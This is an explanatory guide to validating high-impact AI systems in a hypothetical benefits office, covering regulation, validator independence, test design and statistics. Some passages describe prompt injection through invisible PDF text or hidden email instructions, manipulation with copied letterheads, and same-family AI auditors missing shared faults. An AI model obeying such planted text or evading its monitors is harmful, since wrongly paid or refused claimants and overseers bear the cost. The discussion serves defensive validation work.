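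If the same office buys a tool to search its policy manuals, the tool falls outside all three categories. It affects no particular claim, a bad result wastes a few minutes, and the tool can only read documents that staff may already see. That could change if the office adds claimants' files to the index and caseworkers start asking whether a person qualifies, because the tool would then be evaluating claims. Even if they only search the files, a fault could expose thousands of medical records. The tool might still not be high-impact in the US, since a leak is not a decision or action based on the tool's output.

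The third system is an AI agent that reads emails from claimants and updates their addresses and bank details. It doesn't decide who is eligible, but it makes these changes without human approval, and money sent to the wrong account may be impossible to recover. Suppose the agent is limited to changing 50 records a day, the average monthly payment is $1,200, and the office takes five working days to notice an attack. Up to 250 people could miss a payment, at a cost of $300,000. Without the daily limit, an attacker might redirect every payment in the system.

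| System | US memorandum M-25-21 | EU AI Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends decisions on disability claims | High-impact, and presumed so | High-risk | Probably high-impact |
| Searches policy manuals | Not high-impact | Not high-risk | Not high-impact |
| Changes payment records | High-impact under the general definition | Probably not high-risk, unless it can also grant, reduce or stop benefits | Unclear |

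The definitions differ most on the agent. OMB's appears to include it, because it covers actions as well as decisions and the agent's output is the only basis for the change it makes. The EU's list covers evaluating eligibility and granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming benefits, but updating a bank account is arguably none of these. The agent could therefore fall outside the EU category even though it could cause the largest sudden loss of the three systems. An organisation that relies only on the legal label would miss this risk, so it should also send a system through its own gate when the answers on harm or reach are serious enough.

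### How deep the check should go

In M-25-21, OMB says safeguards should be proportionate to the expected risk, but it classifies systems only as high-impact or not. High-impact systems need all the minimum practices, and a system that falls just short needs none of them. It makes more sense to have several levels and to set the depth of the technical and security checks separately.

For the manual search tool, someone outside the project would only need to confirm the description and try some common questions. Once the tool can open medical files, it needs a serious security test, though the technical check can stay fairly small. The payments agent needs a full security validation, and its technical validation should focus on whether it changes the right record and stops when a request is unclear. The benefits recommender needs both checks in full because its errors could be frequent and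 hard to notice, and claimants have a reason to manipulate it.

OMB encourages agencies to streamline approvals for uses with closely related settings and substantially similar risks. For example, two regional offices using the same version of a system on similar claims could share most of a validation, but an office with many more handwritten claims would need some tests of its own.

### A narrow gate or a broad one

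Cost is the obvious argument for requiring validation of fewer systems. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a European Commission estimate that, for certain systems, complying with the high-risk rules costs €23,850 to €40,400 per system, which covers much more than validation. Even the higher figure comes to about €1 per claim in the first year for an office with 40,000 claims, which seems cheap for a system that can take away someone's income. For 50 minor tools, however, the total would be €1.2 million to €2 million.

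Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus postponed the requirements without fixing this. Delaying a useful system also does harm. OPM says that federal hiring takes 87 days on average, and that agencies have been too cautious about using AI to shorten it. If OPM is right that AI would help, unnecessary testing leaves posts empty for longer.

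Scarce expertise may be the best reason to limit how many systems must be validated. Four validators who each work 200 days a year have 800 days between them. If they cover 80 systems, each system gets ten days, which is probably too little to find a subtle fault in a benefits model. Covering only the eight most serious systems would allow 100 days for each.

The argument for requiring validation broadly is that people are bad at guessing which systems are minor. Suppose the benefits office uses AI to sort incoming letters, and the AI sends 0.5% of claims to a queue that nobody checks. Each year, 200 people would wait for a decision that never comes, with no refusal to appeal. Epic's model for predicting missed appointments also sounds minor, like a scheduling aid, but it did much worse in independent tests than in the company's own. If a clinic double-booked patients with high scores, some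 of them would wait longer for care because of a bad prediction.

An organisation can address much of both sides' valid concerns by asking for a short description of every system but reserving full validation for the most serious ones. It should also have an outsider reclassify a random sample of the "minor" systems, much like the repeat readings in the Gujarat experiment. If the outsider often disagrees with the original classifications, either the organisation's criteria for full validation are too narrow or system owners are describing their systems too favourably.

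### Signs of misclassification

A pilot that never ends is the most obvious sign that an office has deployed a system without validating it. Suppose the benefits system is in its fourteenth month as a pilot and handles 10,000 claims a year, a quarter of the caseload. The office has deployed it, whatever is written on the certificate. Every pilot should have an end date and a maximum number of cases, and should stop when it reaches either unless the system has passed validation.

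Splitting is harder to detect. The benefits office could register one tool that extracts diagnoses, another that scores their severity, and a third that turns the score into a draft letter, and describe each as a narrow administrative aid. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, argues that the AI Act has no internal, auditable test for when two systems count as the same. Ferrario is mainly concerned with whether evidence about one system also holds for another, such as two versions of a face recognition system at different airports, but the proposed solution of starting from what a system is for also helps with splitting. An owner can describe a function as broadly or narrowly as it likes, so a reviewer should start from the decision about the claimant and trace it back to every tool that feeds into it. If the tools together produce a recommendation, the organisation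 should classify them together.

The most common excuse for not validating a system is probably that a human makes the decision. FedScoop reports that agencies have often treated AI as outside the high-impact category because it did not decide anything directly. Sometimes this is right, but a reviewer should ask how long the human spends on each case. If caseworkers needed 40 minutes to decide a claim before the system was introduced and now need four, they are almost certainly not reading the whole file. If they still need 40, their review may well be independent, but the office should ask what benefit the system provides.

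## Choosing the validators and giving them access

To have its system validated, the benefits office could ask a data scientist from another team, set up a permanent validation unit, hire an outside firm or, in some places, use a licensed or public body. These validators can be free of the owner's influence in one way and subject to it in another, so asking whether they are "independent" is rarely useful.

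### People, management and money

The three parts of independence in the engineering standard IEEE 1012 show how this can happen.

Technical independence means that the validators had no part in development, work out the problem for themselves and use their own methods where they can. Suppose the owner's scoring script counts a blank output as agreement with the caseworker. Validators who reuse the script will report the same inflated agreement rate as the owner, however honest they are.

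Managerial independence means that the validators choose what to examine and can send their findings to senior management without the owner's approval. They don't have it if, for example, the owner's director decides whether they can test handwritten claims that the owner says are out of scope.

Financial independence protects the testing from cuts by the owner. Suppose proper testing needs 60 days and the project has overspent. An owner who controls the validators' budget can cut the testing to 25 days without changing any findings, and the validators can still truthfully report that they found no serious defects in what they tested.

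The strongest arrangement has all three parts. IEEE 1012 also describes weaker arrangements, down to one in which testers work alongside the developers, and these can be good enough for a minor system.

### Who could do the work

| | Knowledge | Access | Speed | Conflicts of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague from another team | Knows the office and its data, but may never have validated anything | Easy, often through existing accounts | Days | Often shares a director with the owner, and may need a favour in return |
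| Permanent internal unit | Knows the office and its earlier systems, but may share its assumptions | Broad, if senior management guarantees it | Weeks | Depends on the same employer |
| Paid outside firm | Has seen similar systems elsewhere, but must learn how the office works | Whatever the contract allows | Weeks or months, including the time to hire it | Wants the next contract |
| Licensed or public body | Knows the official requirements, but perhaps not this use | A law can guarantee it | Often the slowest | Few commercial ones if somebody else pays, though it may face political pressure |

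A colleague is the least expensive validator. But if the system owner's team will review the colleague's own system next quarter, both sides have a reason to be lenient.

A permanent validation unit probably suits most high-impact systems. Its members improve with practice and remember which vendors have left out information before. After some years, however, they may start to think like their colleagues, and they will then tend to overlook the same problems as the system's owner.

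An outside firm can help with that, and with skills the office seldom needs, such as attacking language models. However, the Gujarat auditors were outside firms too. A firm that the owner picks, and that hopes to be rehired, may be less financially independent than an internal unit with a protected budget. The office can reduce this problem by letting the approving official choose the firm and fixing the fee before testing starts.

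### Separate technical and security teams

Technical validators mostly estimate how often a system goes wrong on ordinary cases, so they need to know statistics and the subject, such as disability law. Security validators look for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit repeatedly, so they need to know how software breaks and how people abuse it. Few people are good at both. The technical team needs access to real claims with reliable answers, while the security team needs test accounts, network details and permission to attack a copy of the system.

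The technical and security teams may each find only half of a problem. Suppose the technical team notices that the system nearly always recommends approval when a claim includes a letter from one hospital. This causes errors on 6 of 3,000 test claims, or 0.2%, so the team records a minor finding. A security tester would ask whether claimants could copy the letterhead. If they could, the error rate would rise once more claimants learned that it worked.

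Conversely, a security tester might show that the system obeys invisible text in a PDF without knowing that some word processors leave invisible text in honest claimants' files. As a simple precaution, both teams can read a shared list of findings every few days and meet before either decides how severe its findings are.

### Effective challenge

Bank supervisors use the term "effective challenge" for what independence should achieve. The Federal Reserve defines it as critical analysis by objective experts who evaluate a model's risk and bring about appropriate changes. They need relevant expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing to get changes made.

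In April 2026, the US bank agencies rescinded SR 11-7, the guidance that made the term standard, and issued a looser version, SR 26-2 (FDIC, *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance*, 2026). They expect the new version to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The change kept effective challenge but gave banks more freedom in how they organise it. According to the Federal Reserve, the quality of validation depends on the rigor of the review "rather than on organizational structure". This is partly right, since a separate unit can be timid, but an outsider can check a reporting line much faster than they can judge rigor. One practical test is whether the validators have changed anything. A unit that has reviewed 60 systems in five years and never delayed one is probably not providing effective challenge.

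Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued final guidelines on AI risk in finance on 7 October 2026, but they are not yet in effect. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that institutions should meet Sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027, and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* states that the 2027 requirements cover oversight and risk management systems, and the 2028 ones cover capability and controls over the AI life cycle. Testing before launch is part of the life cycle, so banks probably have until October 2028 to meet any expectations about it.

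MAS applies its guidelines to all forms of AI, including the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. It plans to consult the industry again in 2027 on what further guidance on AI agents would be useful.

### The EU's two routes

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system must go through a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before the provider puts it on the market or into service. The provider may do this itself, with no outside party involved, which the Act calls internal control. It checks its own quality management and technical documentation, then signs a declaration that the system conforms.

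The alternative is assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved for this work. The notified body examines the provider's quality management and documentation. It can see the training and test data where relevant, ask for more tests, and run its own if the provider's tests don't satisfy it.

Providers in seven of the eight areas on the Act's list of high-risk uses, including education, employment and essential services, use internal control. In the eighth area, biometrics, a provider may choose internal control only if it has fully applied official standards or specifications, and most of the standards were still missing in October 2026. AI in regulated products generally follows the product's assessment procedure, which often already involves a notified body.

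According to the Act's preamble, the legislators limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because professional certifiers had experience with product safety, but the listed uses carry different kinds of risk. The European Commission can extend outside assessment to other listed uses later. This seems a fair reason for starting cautiously, although certifiers will gain little experience with benefits systems if nobody is required to submit them for assessment.

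A notified body may also not be fully independent, because the provider chooses it and pays its fees. National authorities can withdraw its status for poor work, but Gujarat's regulator could also disqualify auditors, and they still reported false readings.

Self-assessment is also the norm in many other places. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers rules and policies on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. Its sample includes the EU but not the United States or China. Of the 136 provisions it lists on evaluation and verification, 90 rely on self-assessment and 30 allow an independent third party. Some provisions offer a choice, so the two groups overlap.

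These numbers describe written provisions and don't measure what happens in practice. Only six of the 136 provisions are binding law, and a sentence in a national strategy counts as much as an article of the AI Act. Schwab and colleagues also found that most provisions that name a test don't specify what counts as passing. Where countries ask for outside checks, they have mostly borrowed them from financial supervision and data protection. For example, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates tells financial institutions to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year.

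### Licensed verification organisations

Several US states are trying to create a more closely regulated kind of outside validator, called an independent verification organisation. These licensed expert bodies assess whether AI systems meet set criteria. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reviews the new laws and proposals.

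In September 2026, California passed the first state framework for designating independent validators. They must show expertise, independence and documented methods, but the state doesn't require anyone to hire them. Connecticut approved a pilot with up to five organisations, and Virginia asked a commission to study whether a similar approach would work. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, but only for large developers of the most advanced models.

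Kalkar and colleagues support the idea but think lawmakers are legislating before its details have been worked out. In their view, most proposals concentrate on catastrophic risks from advanced models and neglect everyday harms, such as those from systems that screen job applicants. They want each finding to cover one version of a system in one use, so that a favourable finding about a vendor's system at one agency would not carry over to the benefits office. They also want a fund to separate those who pay from those who evaluate, similar to what the researchers did in Gujarat. Kalkar and colleagues argue for extending evaluation to ordinary companies, but they work in AI evaluation and would gain from a bigger market for it.

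The Center for Democracy and Technology's warning about badly designed outside assessment is a reason to be careful with licences. A licence shows that an organisation met the state's conditions, but buyers may take it as proof that each of its reports is sound. Many of the US bills acknowledge that there are no settled standards for assessing AI tools or the organisations that verify them. Until such standards exist, the benefits office can't learn much from a licence about the quality of a test.

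### Grading independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on three scales. They designed their protocol mainly for AI agents, and for auditors who use AI themselves.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI shares with the system | How far the evidence can be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The owner or the system reviews itself | The same model family, tools and safeguards | It is the system's own account |
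| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Some tools, safeguards or hosting, with a different model version | The system can't alter the logs, but the operator or provider can |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the owner pays | At most a cloud service | Nobody can alter the records unnoticed once they are signed and logged |
| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays | No trained component | Secure hardware also guards against records that someone faked from the start |

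The overall grade is the lowest of the three, so an auditor that a regulator appoints and pays would still score 0 if it tested a system using a model from the same family. An instruction hidden in an email may well fool both models.

Suppose the office's internal auditors use a second agent from the same model family to check the work of the payments agent, which changes claimants' bank details. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that each agent misses 10% of faults and that 90% of those misses have a shared cause. The second agent would then catch about 99 of every 1,000 faults that the payments agent missed. They also assume that an internal team reports only 60% of what it catches, so about 59 of those faults would be reported.

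An outside firm using the same model family would report about 89 of the 1,000, assuming a 90% reporting rate for outside firms. An internal team with unrelated tools and tamper-proof records would report about 516. In this calculation, changing the tools helps far more than hiring an outside firm.

But Ghanem and Al-Bander chose these percentages rather than measuring them. When they tried other values, the internal team with the same model family reported from 2% to almost 16% of the faults, so the direction of the result is more believable than its size. The calculation also shows a weakness in the rule that the lowest grade sets the overall grade. The internal team that reports 516 faults has an overall grade of 1 and fails the suggested minimum for high-risk systems of 2 on every scale, but an audit that just meets that minimum would report only 458.

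The benefits office can use the main idea without the grades by asking which models its validators use and having people repeat the most important checks. A person doesn't share a model with the agent, though both may struggle to read the same blurred letter. Ghanem and Al-Bander think a conventional audit is enough for a system that only scores applications and leaves the decision to a human.

### The handover package

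Validators can't start until the owner gives them the system and enough information to test it. A workable package has seven items.

| Item | What it contains | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed version | The whole system as the office will run it, including prompts, filters and settings | The validators test something that nobody will use |
| Intended use | The decisions it affects, its users, the people affected, and the uses the owner rules out | Nobody can say which errors matter |
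| Data record | Where the training and test data came from, the dates they cover, and what the owner left out | The validators may test on claims that the system has already seen |
| Owner's results | Scores, test settings, limits set in advance, and results from abandoned versions | The validators can't repeat the tests, or tell how many attempts lie behind the best score |
| Known failures | Cases that went wrong, complaints from any pilot, and attempted repairs | The validators spend their time rediscovering old problems |
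| System diagram | What the system reads, changes and connects to, and where people step in | The security team overlooks a way in |
| Supplier list | Every outside model, dataset, software component and hosting service, with its version | Nobody knows who else can change the system |

A version number isn't enough to identify exactly what is running. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that a software package can, without warning, load fewer safety rules than its name and version suggest. The owner should therefore record what is loaded while the system runs, and the validators should check this on the first and last days.

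The statement of intended use is often too vague to test. Ferrario recommends more precise and testable descriptions for the EU's high-risk systems. "Helps caseworkers process claims" gives validators nothing to measure, but they could test "recommends approval, refusal or closer review of new disability claims from adults, with typed or handwritten evidence in English".

A genuine data record can still mislead. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a survey of 3,413 web addresses in which 74 readings stopped at exactly the software's size limit of about 8 megabytes. A digital fingerprint would have shown that nobody had altered those files, but not that they might be incomplete. Each dataset should therefore come with a note on whether the export finished, which population it covers, and what the owner excluded and why.

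The owner should put its results and known failures in a separate folder, so that the validators can write down their own suspicions before opening it. The organisation should start the testing period on the day the package is complete. Otherwise, an owner could shorten the security test by delivering the system diagram a week before launch.

### Who holds the test data

The validators should hold the data for the decisive tests, and the owner should not see it until testing ends. In the benefits office, the validators could draw 3,000 claims that arrived after development stopped and have specialists decide who was eligible. The owner can comment on the sampling method, because it may know, for example, that one month's scans were faulty, but it should not learn which claims the validators picked.

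This gets harder once the validators find failures, because the owner needs to see them to fix them. The owner can then tune the system to those claims, so they no longer provide a fair test. The validators could split the 3,000 claims into three batches of 1,000, show the owner the failures from one batch, and test the repairs on the next. This allows two rounds of repairs before they need new claims.

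To protect the privacy of medical records, an outside firm's staff can work inside the office's own secure system instead of taking copies away. Made-up claims also avoid the privacy problem and are useful for security tests, but they tend to be tidier than real ones. A system that handles them well may still fail on a stained, faxed letter.

### When a vendor allows only queries

Many organisations buy AI as an online service. The vendor lets them send inputs and see outputs, but doesn't show them the model, its training data or its instructions. The Federal Reserve recognises that banks may not get a vendor's code, data or methodology, but still expects them to validate the product and monitor its results. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that financial institutions in Singapore are accountable for the AI in their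 services even when someone else develops or operates it.

Validators can learn a good deal by querying the system. If they send 1,200 eligible claims and the system recommends refusing 60, its error rate on those claims is 5%, above the office's limit of 3%. The vendor can't use its own figures to dismiss this result if the validators used the service properly and were right that the claims were eligible.

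A good result is harder to interpret. When a failure never appears in n randomly chosen tests, a rule of thumb puts its true rate below 3/n, with about 95% confidence. After 2,000 clean tests, the failure could still affect up to 0.15% of claims, or 60 of the office's 40,000 a year. The rule covers only failures that occur by chance. An attacker who knows the right phrase can trigger a fault every time, even if it would never appear in 2,000 ordinary claims.

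Queries also cannot reliably show why the system made a mistake, or whether its training data included the test claims. And the vendor could replace the model the day after the test. To watch for this, the office can send the same 200 stored claims every week and compare the answers. It first needs to know how much the answers vary when nothing has changed, because many language models give slightly different answers to the same question.

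Testing through queries also reveals the claims to the vendor. The contract should forbid the vendor from keeping or training on them, and the validators should never send the correct answers. Where possible, the validators should use an ordinary customer account so that the vendor can't easily treat the test differently from normal use.

Ghanem and Al-Bander cite earlier research concluding that query access is not enough for a rigorous audit. They add that fuller access isn't enough either if the vendor could have altered the records it provides. When a vendor won't disclose its model and other components, they cap the grade for separation between the auditor's AI and the audited system at 1. Validators can't choose a checking model from a different family if they don't know which family the vendor uses.

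The office has the most power to change these terms before it signs the contract. It can ask for a fixed version, advance notice of changes, the supplier list, and supervised access to the vendor's test records. If the vendor refuses, the office can look for another supplier or limit how it uses the system, for instance by allowing it to recommend approval or closer review, but never refusal.

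## How the technical validation is done

The technical validators first write down what they will measure, on which cases, and which results would count as a failure. They give this plan to the approving official before they run the system, because seeing the scores can sway validators as well as owners.

### Pass limits

The benefits office's main limit is that the system may recommend refusal for at most 3% of eligible claimants. This could mean that the system must wrongly recommend refusal for at most 3% of eligible claimants in the test, or that the test must give good evidence that the true rate is below 3%. The validators adopt the second reading, which is much stricter but makes more sense for a system that can cause people to lose their income. They also record that two specialists in disability law will judge who was eligible, with a third settling any disagreements.

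A system could meet a limit on wrongful refusals by sending every claim for closer review, but it would then save nobody any work. The validators therefore also limit the share of claims it may send for closer review to 30%. They also require that no large group's rate of wrongful refusals be more than two percentage points above everyone else's. In *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a testing framework for UK public bodies, teams set targets at the planning stage, before they collect any data.

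### Whether the method suits the purpose

Bank supervisors call this a check of conceptual soundness. According to the Federal Reserve, it covers the main design choices, the assumptions and the choice of data. The Federal Reserve also says that comparing a model with other models may be more practical than examining its theory. The benefits office, for example, could compare its system with a short checklist based on the eligibility rules. If the checklist did about as well, the office would struggle to justify using AI.

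Mukundan and colleagues' example of a well-chosen target is diabetic eye disease, which software detects in photographs of the retina. The disease causes visible damage, so there is a medical reason to expect the photographs to show it. They contrast this with an employer who predicts how long applicants will stay in a job and treats a low score as a sign of poor diligence. People also leave jobs because of bad conditions or better offers, so even an accurate prediction would not measure diligence.

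The benefits system is somewhere in between. Medical letters are relevant to eligibility, but if the developers trained the system on past decisions, it may have learned caseworkers' habits as well as the law. Amsterdam faced a similar problem with a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the city trained the model on past investigations, although the city admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the training examples were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas the city's existing process flagged only about 7% of people.

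### Inspecting the data and looking for leaks

The validators count missing fields, check the dates, and look for kinds of claims that are absent from the data. They also check the labels, which are the answers the owner treats as correct. Suppose specialists reassess 200 of the owner's test claims and disagree with 16 of the original decisions. About 8% of the labels are then doubtful, which is too many to reliably measure a 3% error rate.

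Test data has leaked when the training data included the test cases or their answers. The system can then score well by repeating memorized answers. A simple program can find exact copies, but other leaks are harder to notice. Someone who applied in 2023 and again in 2024 may have nearly identical files in the training and test data. A file may also reveal the old decision, as the approval stamps did in the earlier example.

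For AI that agencies buy, OMB includes checks that vendors have not trained directly on the test data. Validators usually can't search a commercial language model's training data, but they can change names, dates and other irrelevant details in old test cases and see whether the score drops. A drop would suggest that the model had memorised the cases. It is safer to use cases that didn't exist when the vendor trained the model, or that the vendor has never had access to. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme in 2026 that keeps its test data hidden from developers. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the programme will start with models that process both images and text.

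### Reproducing the owner's results

The validators then rerun the owner's test with the same 2,000 claims and settings. The system should agree with caseworkers on 1,880 claims, or nearly that many if its answers vary between runs. A clear mismatch might mean the owner tested a different version or left out some claims, and the validators should find the reason before continuing.

Even careful teams can fail to reproduce their own analysis exactly. When Amsterdam reran parts of its analysis for Lighthouse Reports, it could not recreate the original split between training and test data. Some figures also differed from those in the city's published bias report by more than rounding could explain, though the results were substantively the same.

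### Testing on fresh claims

Reproducing the owner's score shows only that the owner ran and reported the test correctly. To learn how the system will perform in future, validators need to test it on cases the developers did not use (an out-of-sample test), preferably from a later period (an out-of-time test).

The benefits validators take 1,000 claims that arrived after development stopped. The specialists decide each claim without seeing the system's recommendation or the caseworker's decision, and find that 600 of the claimants were eligible. The system recommended refusing 24 of those 600, or 4.0%.

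Another 600 claims would probably give a slightly different figure, so the validators calculate a 95% confidence interval. If they repeated the exercise many times with new samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The Wilson interval works well for rare errors:

**[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1−p)/n + z²/(4n²))] ÷ (1 + z²/n)**

Here n is the number of eligible claims tested, p is the share that the system wrongly recommended for refusal, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With n = 600 and p = 0.04, the interval is 4.29% ± 1.59 percentage points, or 2.7% to 5.9%.

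The limit of 3% is inside the interval, so the test has not shown whether the system meets it. With 24,000 eligible claims a year, a rate of 4% would mean 960 wrongful recommendations, compared with the 720 that the office allows. The interval corresponds to between about 650 and 1,410 wrongful recommendations a year.

The owner's 94% agreement rate could easily have hidden this. At a 4% error rate, the system would wrongly recommend refusing 48 of the roughly 1,200 eligible people in the owner's test. If caseworkers had also wrongly refused 20 of those 48, the test would count those errors as agreements, and the other 28 would be hard to pick out among the 120 disagreements.

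### How many cases to test

A system can be good enough and still fail because the test was too small. The table gives the chance that the whole 95% Wilson interval will be below 3% if the true rate of wrongful refusals is 2%, which is comfortably within the limit.

| Eligible claims tested | Most wrongful refusals allowed | Chance of showing that the rate is below 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 9 | 24% |
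| 750 | 13 | 36% |
| 1,100 | 21 | 47% |
| 2,000 | 45 | 81% |

With 600 eligible claims, the validators would have failed this good system about three times out of four. They need about 1,100 claims for a roughly even chance of passing it and 2,000 for a chance of about 80%. If the office cares only whether the rate is too high, it could use a one-sided 95% test, which gives a roughly even chance with 750 claims, but it has to choose that test in advance.

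To find 2,000 eligible claimants, the validators would need about 3,300 fresh claims. One specialist would need 2,200 hours to decide them all at 40 minutes each, and the plan calls for two specialists. The validators could save time by checking every claim the system recommends refusing, but only a random sample of the others to estimate how many claimants were eligible. The specialists should receive these claims in mixed order so they can't guess what the system recommended.

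### Comparing groups

Some claimants submit their evidence in other languages, and the office's software translates it before the system reads it. These translated claims make up a quarter of the test.

| | Wrongful refusals | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated claims | 12 of 150 | 8.0% | 4.6% to 13.5% |
| All other claims | 12 of 450 | 2.7% | 1.5% to 4.6% |
| Total | 24 of 600 | 4.0% | 2.7% to 5.9% |

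The difference between the two rates is 5.3 points, with a 95% interval of about 1.5 to 10.9 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The interval doesn't quite rule out a gap within the two-point limit. If a quarter of all eligible claims are translated, the system would wrongly recommend refusal for about 480 people in each group every year, even though the translated group is only a third the size of the other. The untranslated claims haven't passed either, because their interval also includes 3%.

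To find the cause, the validators can have a professional translate the 12 claims again. If the system then recommends approval for most of them, the translation software is probably at fault, and the owner may not need to retrain the model.

The choice of measure can change which group appears to be worse off. Here are some of the results Lighthouse Reports obtained for Amsterdam's original model:

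| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on three of these measures, but a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch. When two groups have different true rates, a model that makes mistakes generally can't perform equally well for both on every measure. Someone therefore has to choose one measure in advance, based on who is harmed. The benefits office is right to look at eligible claimants, because they are the ones who would wrongly lose money.

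If the test includes only 20 claims in some language and the system gets them all right, its true error rate in that language could still be as high as 16%. Testing many groups raises the risk of false alarms. With 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance of at least one, even if the groups don't actually differ. Validators should list the important groups beforehand and check any surprising difference on new claims.

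An office may not hold data on ethnicity or other protected characteristics. In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues used a tool that searches for clusters of people with unusual results without knowing which protected groups they belong to. Such a tool can suggest where to look, but someone still has to work out who is in the cluster and whether the difference is unfair.

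### Unusual and degraded inputs

Real claims arrive with missing pages, coffee stains and dates in the wrong format. Validators can take claims that the system handles correctly, change one thing that shouldn't matter, and count how often the recommendation changes. Suppose they turn 200 correctly approved claims into poor-quality faxes, and the system recommends refusing 14 of them. If a tenth of eligible claims arrive by fax, this fault alone would add 0.7 percentage points to the overall rate of wrongful refusals, almost a quarter of the 3% allowance.

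Validators should also test how the system responds to changes in wording. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), gives the example of a system that detects false reports. Testers make small changes to a report's text to check that a particular keyword doesn't cause the system to classify a true report as false. Validators should then make changes that ought to alter the result. If they remove the only evidence of a disability and the system still recommends approval, it is probably relying on something irrelevant.

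Some errors appear only when two problems occur together, such as handwriting in a translated letter, but there are too many combinations to test them all. Five features of a claim with four possible values each already give 1,024 combinations. *Statement 26*, from the Australian government's Digital Transformation Agency, suggests combinatorial testing, which selects a manageable sample. In this example, 16 well-chosen claims can include every pair of values from different features at least once. These claims help testers find faults but are too few to estimate how common the faults are.

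*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) matches the Act's duties to specific checks. One is to see how the system behaves when part of it breaks, for example when the scanner service stops in the middle of a claim. Another is to check calibration. If the system reports 90% confidence for a group of claims, it should be right on about 90% of them. This matters in the benefits office if the system sends only low-confidence claims for closer review, because an overconfident system would let its mistakes through.

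### Testing with caseworkers

The system only makes recommendations, so its effect on claimants depends on what caseworkers do with them. Suppose 20 caseworkers each decide 50 test claims, including three from eligible people whom the system wrongly recommends refusing. If they catch 33 of those 60 errors, or 55%, about 430 of the 960 wrongful recommendations a year would become refusals at that rate.

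This estimate is probably too optimistic. The test includes more errors than caseworkers would see in practice, when the system would wrongly recommend refusing an eligible claimant in only about one claim in 40. People tend to pay less attention when errors are rare. Caseworkers may also check more carefully during the test because they know someone is watching. The validators should record how long each decision takes and, if possible, repeat the test after caseworkers have used the system for a few weeks.

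The validators also need to compare caseworkers' decisions with and without the system's recommendation. They can show the recommendation on a random half of the claims, hide it on the other half, and check the final decisions in both halves against the specialists' answers. A system with a 4% error rate might still help caseworkers make fewer mistakes than they would alone, or it might lead them to change correct decisions to wrong ones.

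Amsterdam's experience shows the value of trials in real conditions. The city first tested its model on applications from 2021 and 2022, and experts checked the ones it flagged. Lighthouse Reports found that the model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as others. After the city reweighted the training data, most of that gap disappeared. But in a live pilot from June to August 2023, the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and women than men. It also led to more investigations without being noticeably better at finding applications that deserved one. The city shelved the model that November. The causes are hard to separate, partly because the model had completely replaced the old screening process, so the pilot had no comparison group.

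### Language models and AI graders

Testing each claim several times shows how much a language model's answers vary, but it doesn't replace testing more claims. Suppose validators test 200 claims five times each, and the correlation between errors on the same claim is 0.8. By the formula given earlier for similar reviewers, the 1,000 results provide as much information as about 238 independent ones. In its AI 800-3 report, NIST uses statistical models that separate variation between questions from variation between repeated runs and estimate how hard each question is.

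Open answers are also harder to grade than a choice between approval and refusal. The benefits system gives a reason for each recommendation, and two correct reasons can use different words. Validators often use another language model to check whether the file supports the reason, but they then need to test that model's grading.

Suppose specialists grade 400 reasons and find that the file doesn't support 40 of them. The AI grader catches 32 of those 40 but also wrongly flags 18 of the 360 sound reasons. It agrees with the specialists 93.5% of the time, which sounds impressive until one notices that a grader that approved everything would score 90%. It is more useful to report that it catches 80% of bad reasons and has a false alarm rate of 5%. The validators can then correct its results on a larger set of similar answers:

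**estimated share of bad reasons = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)**

If the grader flags 12% of all reasons, the estimate is (12 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5), or 9.3%. This correction works only if the grader makes the same kinds of errors on the larger set, so people should check some of those answers too.

### Testing the whole system and its tools

Many AI systems consist of several parts. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere et al., 2026) describes a hiring system that extracts information from résumés, scores applicants and produces a shortlist for recruiters. If the extraction step misses a qualification, the scoring step can work correctly and the system can still reject a suitable applicant. Validators should therefore test the complete system, then test each part they can access to locate any faults.

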